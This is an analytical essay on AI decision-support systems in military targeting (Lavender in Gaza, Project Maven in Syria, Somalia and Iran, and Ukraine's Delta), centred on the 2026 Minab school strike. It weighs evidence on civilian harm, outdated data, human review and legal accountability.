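Israel's military leadership loosened its rules for air strikes at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times article, reported that the change let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk, according to a Reuters summary in Dawn.

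According to Country News, the journalists interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select and vet targets. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its methods were lawful. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* adds that the military used disputed methods to estimate the risk to civilians. If those estimates were too low, some strikes endangered more people than the rules allowed, even though the officers followed the procedure.

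These rules probably mattered more than the speed of the identity check. In an invented example, an army strikes 1,000 people at home whom a machine marked as militants, 100 of them wrongly, and each strike kills three bystanders on average. The strikes kill 3,100 people who were not militants. A perfect identity check would prevent 100 strikes and 400 of those deaths. Reducing the average number of bystanders killed from three to one would prevent 2,000. The identity check would matter more if the machine were less accurate or fewer bystanders were present.

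The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* also argues that the important dispute is about the limits on expected civilian deaths. It points out that even the 2024 Lavender investigation described an estimate of civilian harm as a condition for bombing. The officer who took 20 seconds was therefore followed by another safeguard, which compared the expected deaths with a limit that the leadership had raised.

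Estimates of civilian harm can also help a commander plan a less harmful strike. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post, describes a building with another structure on one side and open space on the other. Software can show that attacking from the open side would endanger fewer people, so the commander has a reason to change the strike rather than reject it. This helps only if someone wants to reduce the harm when it is already below the limit.

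People also dispute how high the limits went. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary named after the Israeli military's abbreviation for collateral damage, draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence insiders. Its directors, Abraham and Szor, describe the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional in *‘NAZA’* (2026). In Eichner's *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim* (2026), an Israeli air force colonel denies that anyone approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* (2026) quotes a veteran who objects to authorising the potential killing of 300. The two accounts do not conflict, because 300 is below the figure the colonel denied. Both figures are far above the 20 civilians that mid-ranking officers could endanger on their own authority.

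### Maven in Syria and Iran

Maven contributed to a disputed strike long before the war with Iran. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. While most surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

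If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was a human's conclusion that the people inside were a threat. A more accurate detector would not have corrected that conclusion, and the commander had little time to look for other evidence because a raid was under way 300 metres from the vehicle.

According to CSIS, more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. This is the best available measure of the war's pace. Shereshevsky cites reports that decision-support systems played a central role in American and Israeli operations there.

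The figure measures how fast the United States struck, not how fast anyone reviewed the targets. Planners can choose fixed sites such as airfields weeks before a war, and 20 reviewers could give each of 1,000 such targets half an hour in just over three eight-hour shifts. A mobile missile launcher that Maven finds during the fighting may leave only minutes for review. To judge the quality of review, outsiders would need to know how many of the 1,000 targets were chosen before the war, how many were found during it, and how many other proposals the staff refused. The pace of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready, not only on the software.

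### Delta and similar systems in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta is closer to a shared map than to a list of people to attack. It combines reports from drones, satellites, other sensors and troops, and image-recognition software helps users find vehicles in drone video. Other Ukrainian software, such as GIS Arta, matches a reported target with artillery that can reach it. The software therefore suggests what an object is and which unit could hit it, and a commander decides whether to fire. According to Lamensch, Palantir also supplies Ukraine with platforms that combine satellite pictures, drone video and battlefield data for targeting and planning.

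The commander's best chance to override this kind of advice comes before firing, because nobody can recall an artillery shell. Outsiders cannot easily establish how well commanders use that chance. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed reports from Ukraine, Gaza and Project Maven, and caution that the precise role of such a system in any particular use of force is difficult to identify without privileged access.

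The battlefield also affects which mistakes outsiders hear about. If software mislabels a burnt-out truck in an empty field, the unit may waste a shell without anyone outside it knowing. The same mistake in a crowded city can kill a family and prompt an investigation. Ukraine's systems could therefore attract fewer complaints than Israel's even if their labels were no more accurate.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

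The most direct attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians comes from Somalia, where the United States has attacked the Islamist group al-Shabaab for many years. In November 2026, the news site The Intercept and Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm, jointly published *Maven's dawn*, an analysis by Namir Shabibi (2026). *Maven's dawn* relies on reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven reached Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. It compares Airwars' records for the two years before that month with those for the two years after.

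Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts. The rates per strike and the last column are calculated from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times as many |
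| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times the share |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

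The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the increase could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, samples of this size would still differ by that much roughly one time in four.

Looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the higher toll per strike. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". US forces could previously attack suspected al-Shabaab members only if they judged them a threat to the United States. Afterwards they could attack anyone they considered a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Brian Castner told Democracy Now! that the change also ended a requirement of near certainty before each strike, and that he thought it had made a huge difference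 to civilian casualties. Even without AI, there would be more strikes if forces could attack more people, and more harm per strike if they needed less certainty.

The two causes are harder to separate because the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived. The two years before Maven therefore include 15 months under strict rules and nine under loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the two years after Maven arrived would hold the rules roughly constant but leave even fewer strikes to count. Lower-level commanders also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

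No one outside the military can tell which strikes used Maven, because the number of strikes its algorithms aided is classified. Bot Mutiny quotes the analysis as calling it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample of cases. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers had trained them on thousands of hours of video from there.

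The analysis finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. The counts support that limited conclusion but do not rule out a benefit. If looser rules would have led to 100 deaths without Maven, and Maven helped crews avoid 21 of them, the recorded count would still be 79.

Later events suggest that policy strongly influences the number of strikes. After Trump returned to office and lifted restrictions again, the United States carried out 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a count by the research organisation New America that puts this above the total for the Bush, Obama and Biden administrations combined. The US military had Maven throughout Biden's four years, yet it struck Somalia fewer times in those years than in 2025 alone.

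The death counts are uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had found between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while the US military acknowledged two. The 2026 analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars must have added or reassessed cases since the 2020 report. If its researchers found recent strikes easier to document than older ones, better recording could explain part of the rise after 2017.

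### Whether faster targeting erodes restraint

The Somalia analysis covers civilian harm from each strike and from all strikes combined. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, are more concerned with the total. The law of armed conflict does not require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies often hold back for moral, practical or operational reasons, or because they cannot find and strike everything. Software that finds targets faster makes that inability less of a limit, so an army can destroy far more without breaking the law. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year.

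This argument applies even if every recommendation is correct and a commander approves each one after careful review, free of automation bias. Shereshevsky, whose own study found no evidence of automation bias, regards the loss of restraint as the more profound risk. He stresses that the argument rests on theory, not empirical findings.

A commander who spares a lawful target breaks no rule of the law of armed conflict. The claim that a shortage of targets used to restrain armies is harder to test, but Gaza offers some evidence. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet discussion held about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi answered that the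 army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. The shortage of targets had evidently ended, but the daily average fell from 750 in the first two days to about 410 over the next 33. One explanation is that the army used up a list it had prepared in peacetime and then depended on new targets, which software helped to supply. If so, AI's main effect was to let the army keep bombing for weeks at a pace that analysts alone could not have sustained.

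A longer list leads to more strikes only if the army has the weapons to attack the additional targets and wants to attack them. An air force that can carry out 200 strikes a day can't carry out more when its list grows from 300 targets to 3,000, although it can choose better targets. US forces under Biden had Maven but seldom struck Somalia. Shereshevsky accepts that motives matter and considers the danger greatest where deep hostility gives an army reason to hit as many targets as possible.

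It is uncertain whether such an army would strike less without the software. Suppose its staff can find 100 well-supported targets a day on their own and 400 with the software. If the army would have stopped at 100 without it, the software adds 300 strikes. If the army would have attacked 400 places anyway, 300 of them on weak evidence, the software adds no strikes and may spare some civilians.

Netanyahu reportedly replied to Halevi, "I don't care about targets," and told the army to bring down buildings, which supports the second possibility. Air forces also destroyed whole cities in the Second World War without software to select individual targets. But those air forces operated under weaker rules, and a modern army's lawyers may refuse to approve a building without a stated military purpose. Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide (an accusation Israel rejects), argues that AI supplied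 this legal approval as well as the targets, and that killing on this scale would have been impossible without it. Shereshevsky treats the question as open. Halevi's answer shows that a shortage of approved targets was a constraint in the first days, but it doesn't show how long the government would have accepted that constraint.

### Why refusing single strikes cannot limit the total

The number of strikes equals the number of recommendations multiplied by the share that people approve, and an operator with an override can influence only that share. Suppose 20 of every 100 recommendations are faulty and reviewers reject exactly those. The army then carries out 80 strikes a day if it receives 100 recommendations and 800 if it receives 1,000, even though the reviewers are equally careful. To keep the total at 80, they would also have to reject 720 faultless recommendations.

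Harm to civilians accumulates in the same way. Under the reported Israeli rule, officers could approve 50 strikes in a day that each endangered 20 civilians, putting 1,000 civilians at risk without exceeding the per-strike limit. The daily limit that the military removed in October 2023 applied to the total. A daily limit of 200, for example, would have stopped approvals after ten such strikes, even if the eleventh was as well supported as the first.

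Judging each strike separately, as happens under Article 57, can also hide the trade-off across a whole campaign. An officer reviewing strikes one at a time might accept a risk to 20 civilians to kill one junior fighter. A commander considering 100 such strikes together would weigh a risk to 2,000 civilians against the deaths of 100 junior fighters, and might well refuse.

Shereshevsky and Shany propose changing how the law judges proportionality. One option is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to permit strikes that cause such harm only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would struggle to define "high-value" and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. A fixed threshold would reduce the harm each strike may cause but would not limit how many strikes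 an army carries out. A daily limit on the number of civilians put at risk would restrict strikes more directly, but only if the army estimated that number honestly.

The power to limit a campaign therefore belongs mainly to the people who set thresholds and daily limits and decide how many targets the software may propose. They make these decisions before an operator sees the first recommendation.

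### Secret records and missing comparisons

Yuval Abraham wrote the 2024 investigation of Lavender and co-directed *NAZA*, so the film's 24 insiders may include some of his original six sources. A separate team at The New York Times interviewed over 100 people, and the military acknowledged the change in its rules. The evidence for looser limits on civilian harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for 20-second approvals.

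Those who defend the systems also have interests at stake. Bot Mutiny quotes a Palantir spokesperson who called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians, but the records that could test this claim are secret. US Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Outside monitors can still count strikes and collect reports of deaths, but they can no longer compare their findings with the military's.

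Secrecy makes it hard to judge Lavender's effect in Gaza, but releasing every record would not isolate that effect. The government's aims and the rules on civilian harm changed in the same days that Lavender came into heavy use, and no part of the army fought the same war without it. A fairer comparison may still be possible in Somalia, because the Pentagon knows which strikes Maven aided. It could compare those strikes with unaided ones from the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets, and count how many recommendations commanders refused.

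## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. According to unnamed US officials, a military database still listed it as part of that base when American officers prepared their targets. Humans may well have made the final decision, as Admiral Cooper gave assurances they always do, but this did not prevent the strike on the school.

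### The death toll

Airwars (2026) counts between 157 and 168 dead, including 123 to 125 children, and has identified 157 of them by name. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a total of 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

Earlier figures were higher than the prosecutor's count. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 dead, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers. The 168 may originally have been the total for everyone killed, because the prosecutor's count replaced an earlier total of 168 dead. The prosecutor's figure is more credible because, as an Iranian official, he had little reason to lower the toll. He counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although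 many reports describe a girls' school.

Accounts of the attack differ too. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at around 11:16 a.m. and another less than a minute later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the attack between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. and reports three missiles. According to Democracy Now!, the research group Forensic Architecture and Sky News found that the neighbourhood came under attack again while families and rescuers were there.

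The school had already begun sending children home because the war had started. Many parents said the strike came half an hour or less after the school's first message.

### What officials have acknowledged and what others have reported

The US government has acknowledged very little. Cooper told a House committee in May that his staff had examined 39 reported incidents of civilian harm and that only Minab "correlated with a US strike". He said the school was on an active IRGC base and did not accept responsibility. President Trump blamed Iran and suggested it might have Tomahawk cruise missiles. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in this war known to use Tomahawks.

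The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, but that the government had not formally released any findings. The Pentagon's inquiry remained unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Unnamed officials have told reporters much more. In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers at US Central Command had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. CNN later reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about the age of such data. According to Egypt Independent, an official told CNN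 that investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, and that the delay since then reflected failures going back years.

Bloomberg reported in September on the unreleased Pentagon inquiry, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline is misleading because AI is only one of the four. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg's article about a document the public cannot read, so they are weaker evidence than their detail suggests.

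How Maven came to recommend the site can only be inferred. The simplest explanation is that it used the DIA's label. If so, Just Security argues, the software may have "laundered" an existing error by making an old label look like fresh analysis. In March, officials thought an AI system was unlikely to be the source of the error. Officials have not released anything that shows what Maven displayed, whether it gave a confidence score, or how long anyone looked at the result.

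### How the error passed each check

The error had to get past several people before a missile could hit the school. The table combines the reported sequence of events with the usual stages of US targeting.

| Step | Who could have stopped the error | What they would have needed | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Intelligence analysts | A recent satellite picture or the school's website | Unnamed officials and satellite images |
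| Target preparation | Officers at Central Command | A warning that the record was old, and time to act on it | Unnamed officials, who say the warnings existed |
| Maven's recommendation | The software's designers and users | A display of the label's source and date | Bloomberg's reporting on the inquiry |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | A source other than the database | Inference from US doctrine |
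| Approval | The commander | Notice that nobody had rechecked the building | Inference: officials have not described the approval |
| Missile flight | The firing ship and its headquarters | A live picture of the school and a link to the missile | Inference |

The database error was the easiest to correct because analysts had about ten years to do it. Between 2013 and 2016, Iranians fenced the building off from the base, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Satellite images showed the coloured walls by 2018. Reuters found years of photographs of the pupils online and an entry for the school in a local business listing.

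A letter to the Secretary of Defense, published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), cites public reports that an analyst questioned the site's classification as early as 2019. The military nevertheless kept revalidating the site as a legitimate target. The letter asks why the Pentagon ignored the analyst's concerns and what formal procedures it has for handling them.

In March, investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had newer information that failed to reach Central Command. If it did, the two organisations needed a better way to share corrections, but if nobody had updated the record, analysts needed to look at the site again.

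Central Command's officers had another chance to catch the error while preparing the target. According to Just Security, US doctrine requires them to review all available intelligence rather than simply accept an old label from a database. The New Arab says their target-development platform had alerts for outdated intelligence that needed to be verified again. According to KEYT, CNN's sources said senior commanders ignored such alerts for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

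If that account is correct, people overrode a warning rather than missing it because they trusted the software too much. The authority to override a machine lets a person correct its mistakes, but it can also let them disregard a correct alarm. It is unclear whether the alerts appeared in Maven itself or in another system that supplied it with data.

A military lawyer probably could not have caught the error from the target file alone. If the file described the building as part of a naval base, the lawyer would have seen a lawful target and had little reason to expect children inside. A second person's approval adds little protection when both people rely on the same record. To catch the error, the lawyer would have needed either the alert about the record's age or a picture from another source.

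The commander who approved the attack may have faced the same difficulty. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, which included the school and other buildings in the compound. This pattern suggests that planners selected several points within what they regarded as one base. A commander who saw a single entry for the base would have had less chance to question one building than one who saw a separate picture and date for each building.

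Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is consistent with US policy and Cooper's assurance, but Petraeus did not cite a record of the approval. Even if he is right, that person may have approved a long list of targets without examining the school building.

Aborting the strike would have been very difficult once the missiles were in flight. Current Tomahawks can receive new instructions in flight, but someone would first have had to learn that the building was a school. If the surviving teacher's account is right, the second missile hit less than a minute after the first. In that time, a crew would have had to see the damage, recognise children among the casualties, get a decision and send the instruction. The later attack described by Forensic Architecture might have left more time, if anyone was watching the site. Just Security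 asks whether officers reassessed the target between hits or had programmed all the missiles in advance.

### Whether AI or bad data was at fault

Public debate about the Minab strike soon turned to whether AI had chosen the school as a target. The Guardian's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* points instead to a database that nobody had updated after the building became a school. It also rejects the idea that the chatbot Claude picked the target, since the targeting system was Maven.

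A similar error happened without modern AI in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. Officers using spreadsheets and the same DIA record could also have put the Minab school on a target list. Correcting the record would probably have removed the reason to propose the building, with or without Maven, so bad data was a more basic cause than the software.

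Events before the war also support this explanation. The military reportedly kept revalidating the site after an analyst had questioned it, at a time when no one needed hundreds of targets overnight, so slower human procedures had also failed.

But whether the bad data misled people depended on which checks they made. Requiring a recent satellite picture of each building could have revealed the playground. So could requiring someone to clear the alert about the age of a target's data before approving the target.

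AI could have weakened those checks by helping planners assemble targets faster than the remaining staff could verify them, or by making an outdated label more convincing. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI made one isolated mistake is too narrow, because such systems can amplify existing failures. That is plausible for Minab, but showing that it happened would require evidence that people would have checked the building if they had not had Maven.

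Staff cuts are consistent with both explanations. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental harm to civilians, and Erfan reports that cuts had gutted it before the strike. If 20 analysts can recheck a campaign's first 1,000 targets in 25 hours, five would need 100 hours. Software that produces the target list quickly does not shorten this check, but it can lead commanders to believe that five analysts are enough.

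The two explanations can therefore both be correct about what went wrong. An old record can supply the false information, staff cuts can remove people who might correct it, and the remaining staff can fail to check it because they rely on AI. The explanations conflict when people use either one to assign all the blame. Blaming AI alone excuses those who left the record uncorrected for ten years and those who bypassed the warnings, while blaming the data alone excuses those who built and used a fast process with no effective check on its inputs.

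### Changes to Maven and to targeting procedure

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The reported changes include new flags in Maven, wider use of publicly available sources and another check of planned targets before approval.

| Reported change | Failure it addresses | How it could still fail |
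|---|---|---|
| Maven flags inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence | A label can contradict newer evidence without anyone noticing | Commanders may bypass the flag |
| Staff and software use more open sources | The database can miss what is visible online or in commercial images | Open sources can be old, incomplete or deliberately false |
| Staff recheck planned targets before approval | A building's use can change after its last review | The recheck may consult the same old record |

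The flags would have helped only someone who did not know that the DIA's data was old, and CNN's sources described a commander who knew and went ahead anyway. The military could address that failure by blocking approval until a named person had examined the conflicting evidence and recorded a reason for continuing. Commanders might still give poor reasons, but investigators could identify who gave them.

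Open sources address the missing information more directly. The school's website, the business listing and commercial satellite pictures all came from outside the DIA. An enemy could invent a website to protect a real base, so a website alone should not settle a building's status, but it is enough reason for someone to look at recent pictures before firing.

Using AI to check AI-assisted targeting can save scarce staff time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets have outdated labels. A program that compares each label with recent pictures and public records catches 16 of them and misses four. It also raises false alarms on 5 percent of the other 980, for a total of 65 flags. At half an hour each, staff can investigate all the flags in about 33 hours, instead of spending 500 hours on the full list.

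If the program used the same database that had supplied the labels, it would repeat their errors and flag none of the 20. Its matching results would also look like a second confirmation, so reviewers might become more confident in the wrong targets. Buying the checking program from another company would not help if both programs used the same records.

A checking program can also lack independence if developers train its image-recognition model on pictures labelled from the old database. The model may learn to classify a walled-off school beside a base as military, and a new picture would not fully correct that mistake. To test for it, the military could run the program on buildings whose use had changed and whose confirmed labels its developers had never seen, then count how many changes it detected.

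None of the reported changes replaces the staff who were cut. More flags could add to the workload of those who remain. In the example above, three out of four flags would be false alarms, and reviewers under pressure could learn to dismiss them all.

### Legal assessments

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September on two strikes of 28 February, the one on the school and another on a sports centre in Lamerd that killed at least 22 people. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in Minab. A criminal court would require a higher standard of proof. The mission also said that the United States had not answered its requests for information or fully disclosed the results of its own investigation.

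According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that US forces had deliberately aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base next door. This finding is compatible with the account of an outdated database, because officers can deliberately aim at a building that they wrongly believe is military. Individual guilt may depend on whether they knew it was a school.

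Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the mission's reasoning, although it considers the war itself an act of aggression and expresses no doubt that both sides committed war crimes. One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" usually describes attacks not directed at a specific military target, which poorly fits a precise missile aimed at a particular building on the basis of false information. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) treats the strike as a direct attack based on outdated intelligence and considers intent hard to establish.

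The case for a breach of the duty to take precautions is stronger. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that Article 57 requires. Just Security reaches a similar conclusion because the building was a fixed site, its use had changed years before, and ordinary satellite pictures showed the change. It notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief as a defence, but a belief that nobody had checked for ten years may not be reasonable.

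According to Just Security, a war-crimes prosecution under the statute of the International Criminal Court would probably fail if nobody in the chain knew that the building was a school. Lawfare considers whether recklessness could be enough. CNN's later account of bypassed warnings matters because a commander who knowingly accepts unreliable data is more culpable than one who never learns that it is old. But a commander does not learn from a warning about an outdated record that children are in the building. The warning's weight as evidence would depend on its exact wording and how many other targets carried the same warning.

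A US court-martial for dereliction of duty may be more realistic. According to Just Security, prosecutors would have to prove only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, not that anyone intended to hit a school. The offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so civilian analysts and the company that supplies the software could not be charged with it. Prosecutors would also have to connect the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when several offices each relied on another to check.

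### One school among more than 13,000 targets

The Minab strike is strong evidence that human approval can fail to stop a serious error even when correct information is publicly available. One case is enough to disprove the claim that giving a person the final decision guarantees a meaningful check. It can also reveal specific weaknesses, such as warnings that commanders can bypass and reviews that reuse an old label.

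The Minab case cannot establish how often such errors happen. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), a post on a Duke University website, puts the number of targets that US forces struck in Iran at over 13,660. One wrong target among them would be about 0.007 percent, but nobody outside the military knows how many other labels were wrong. A strike on an empty warehouse with an outdated label may never prompt an inquiry. Cooper's statement that only one of 39 reported incidents matched a US strike does not settle the question, because the UN mission also held the United States responsible for the strike in Lamerd, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

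The introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) calls the civilian toll remarkably low for the more than 15,000 targets that the United States and Israel had struck by late March. A low toll could result from careful review, but also from remote targets or accurate weapons. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need to examine the refused targets as well as the approved ones.

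The Minab strike alone cannot show whether Maven made an error like this more likely. The Pentagon could learn more by comparing how often reviewers caught outdated labels in target lists prepared with Maven's help and in lists prepared without it. The most useful evidence about the school strike itself would be the target file as the approving officer saw it, including the date of the building's last review, any warnings attached to it, and the time between opening the file and approving the strike.
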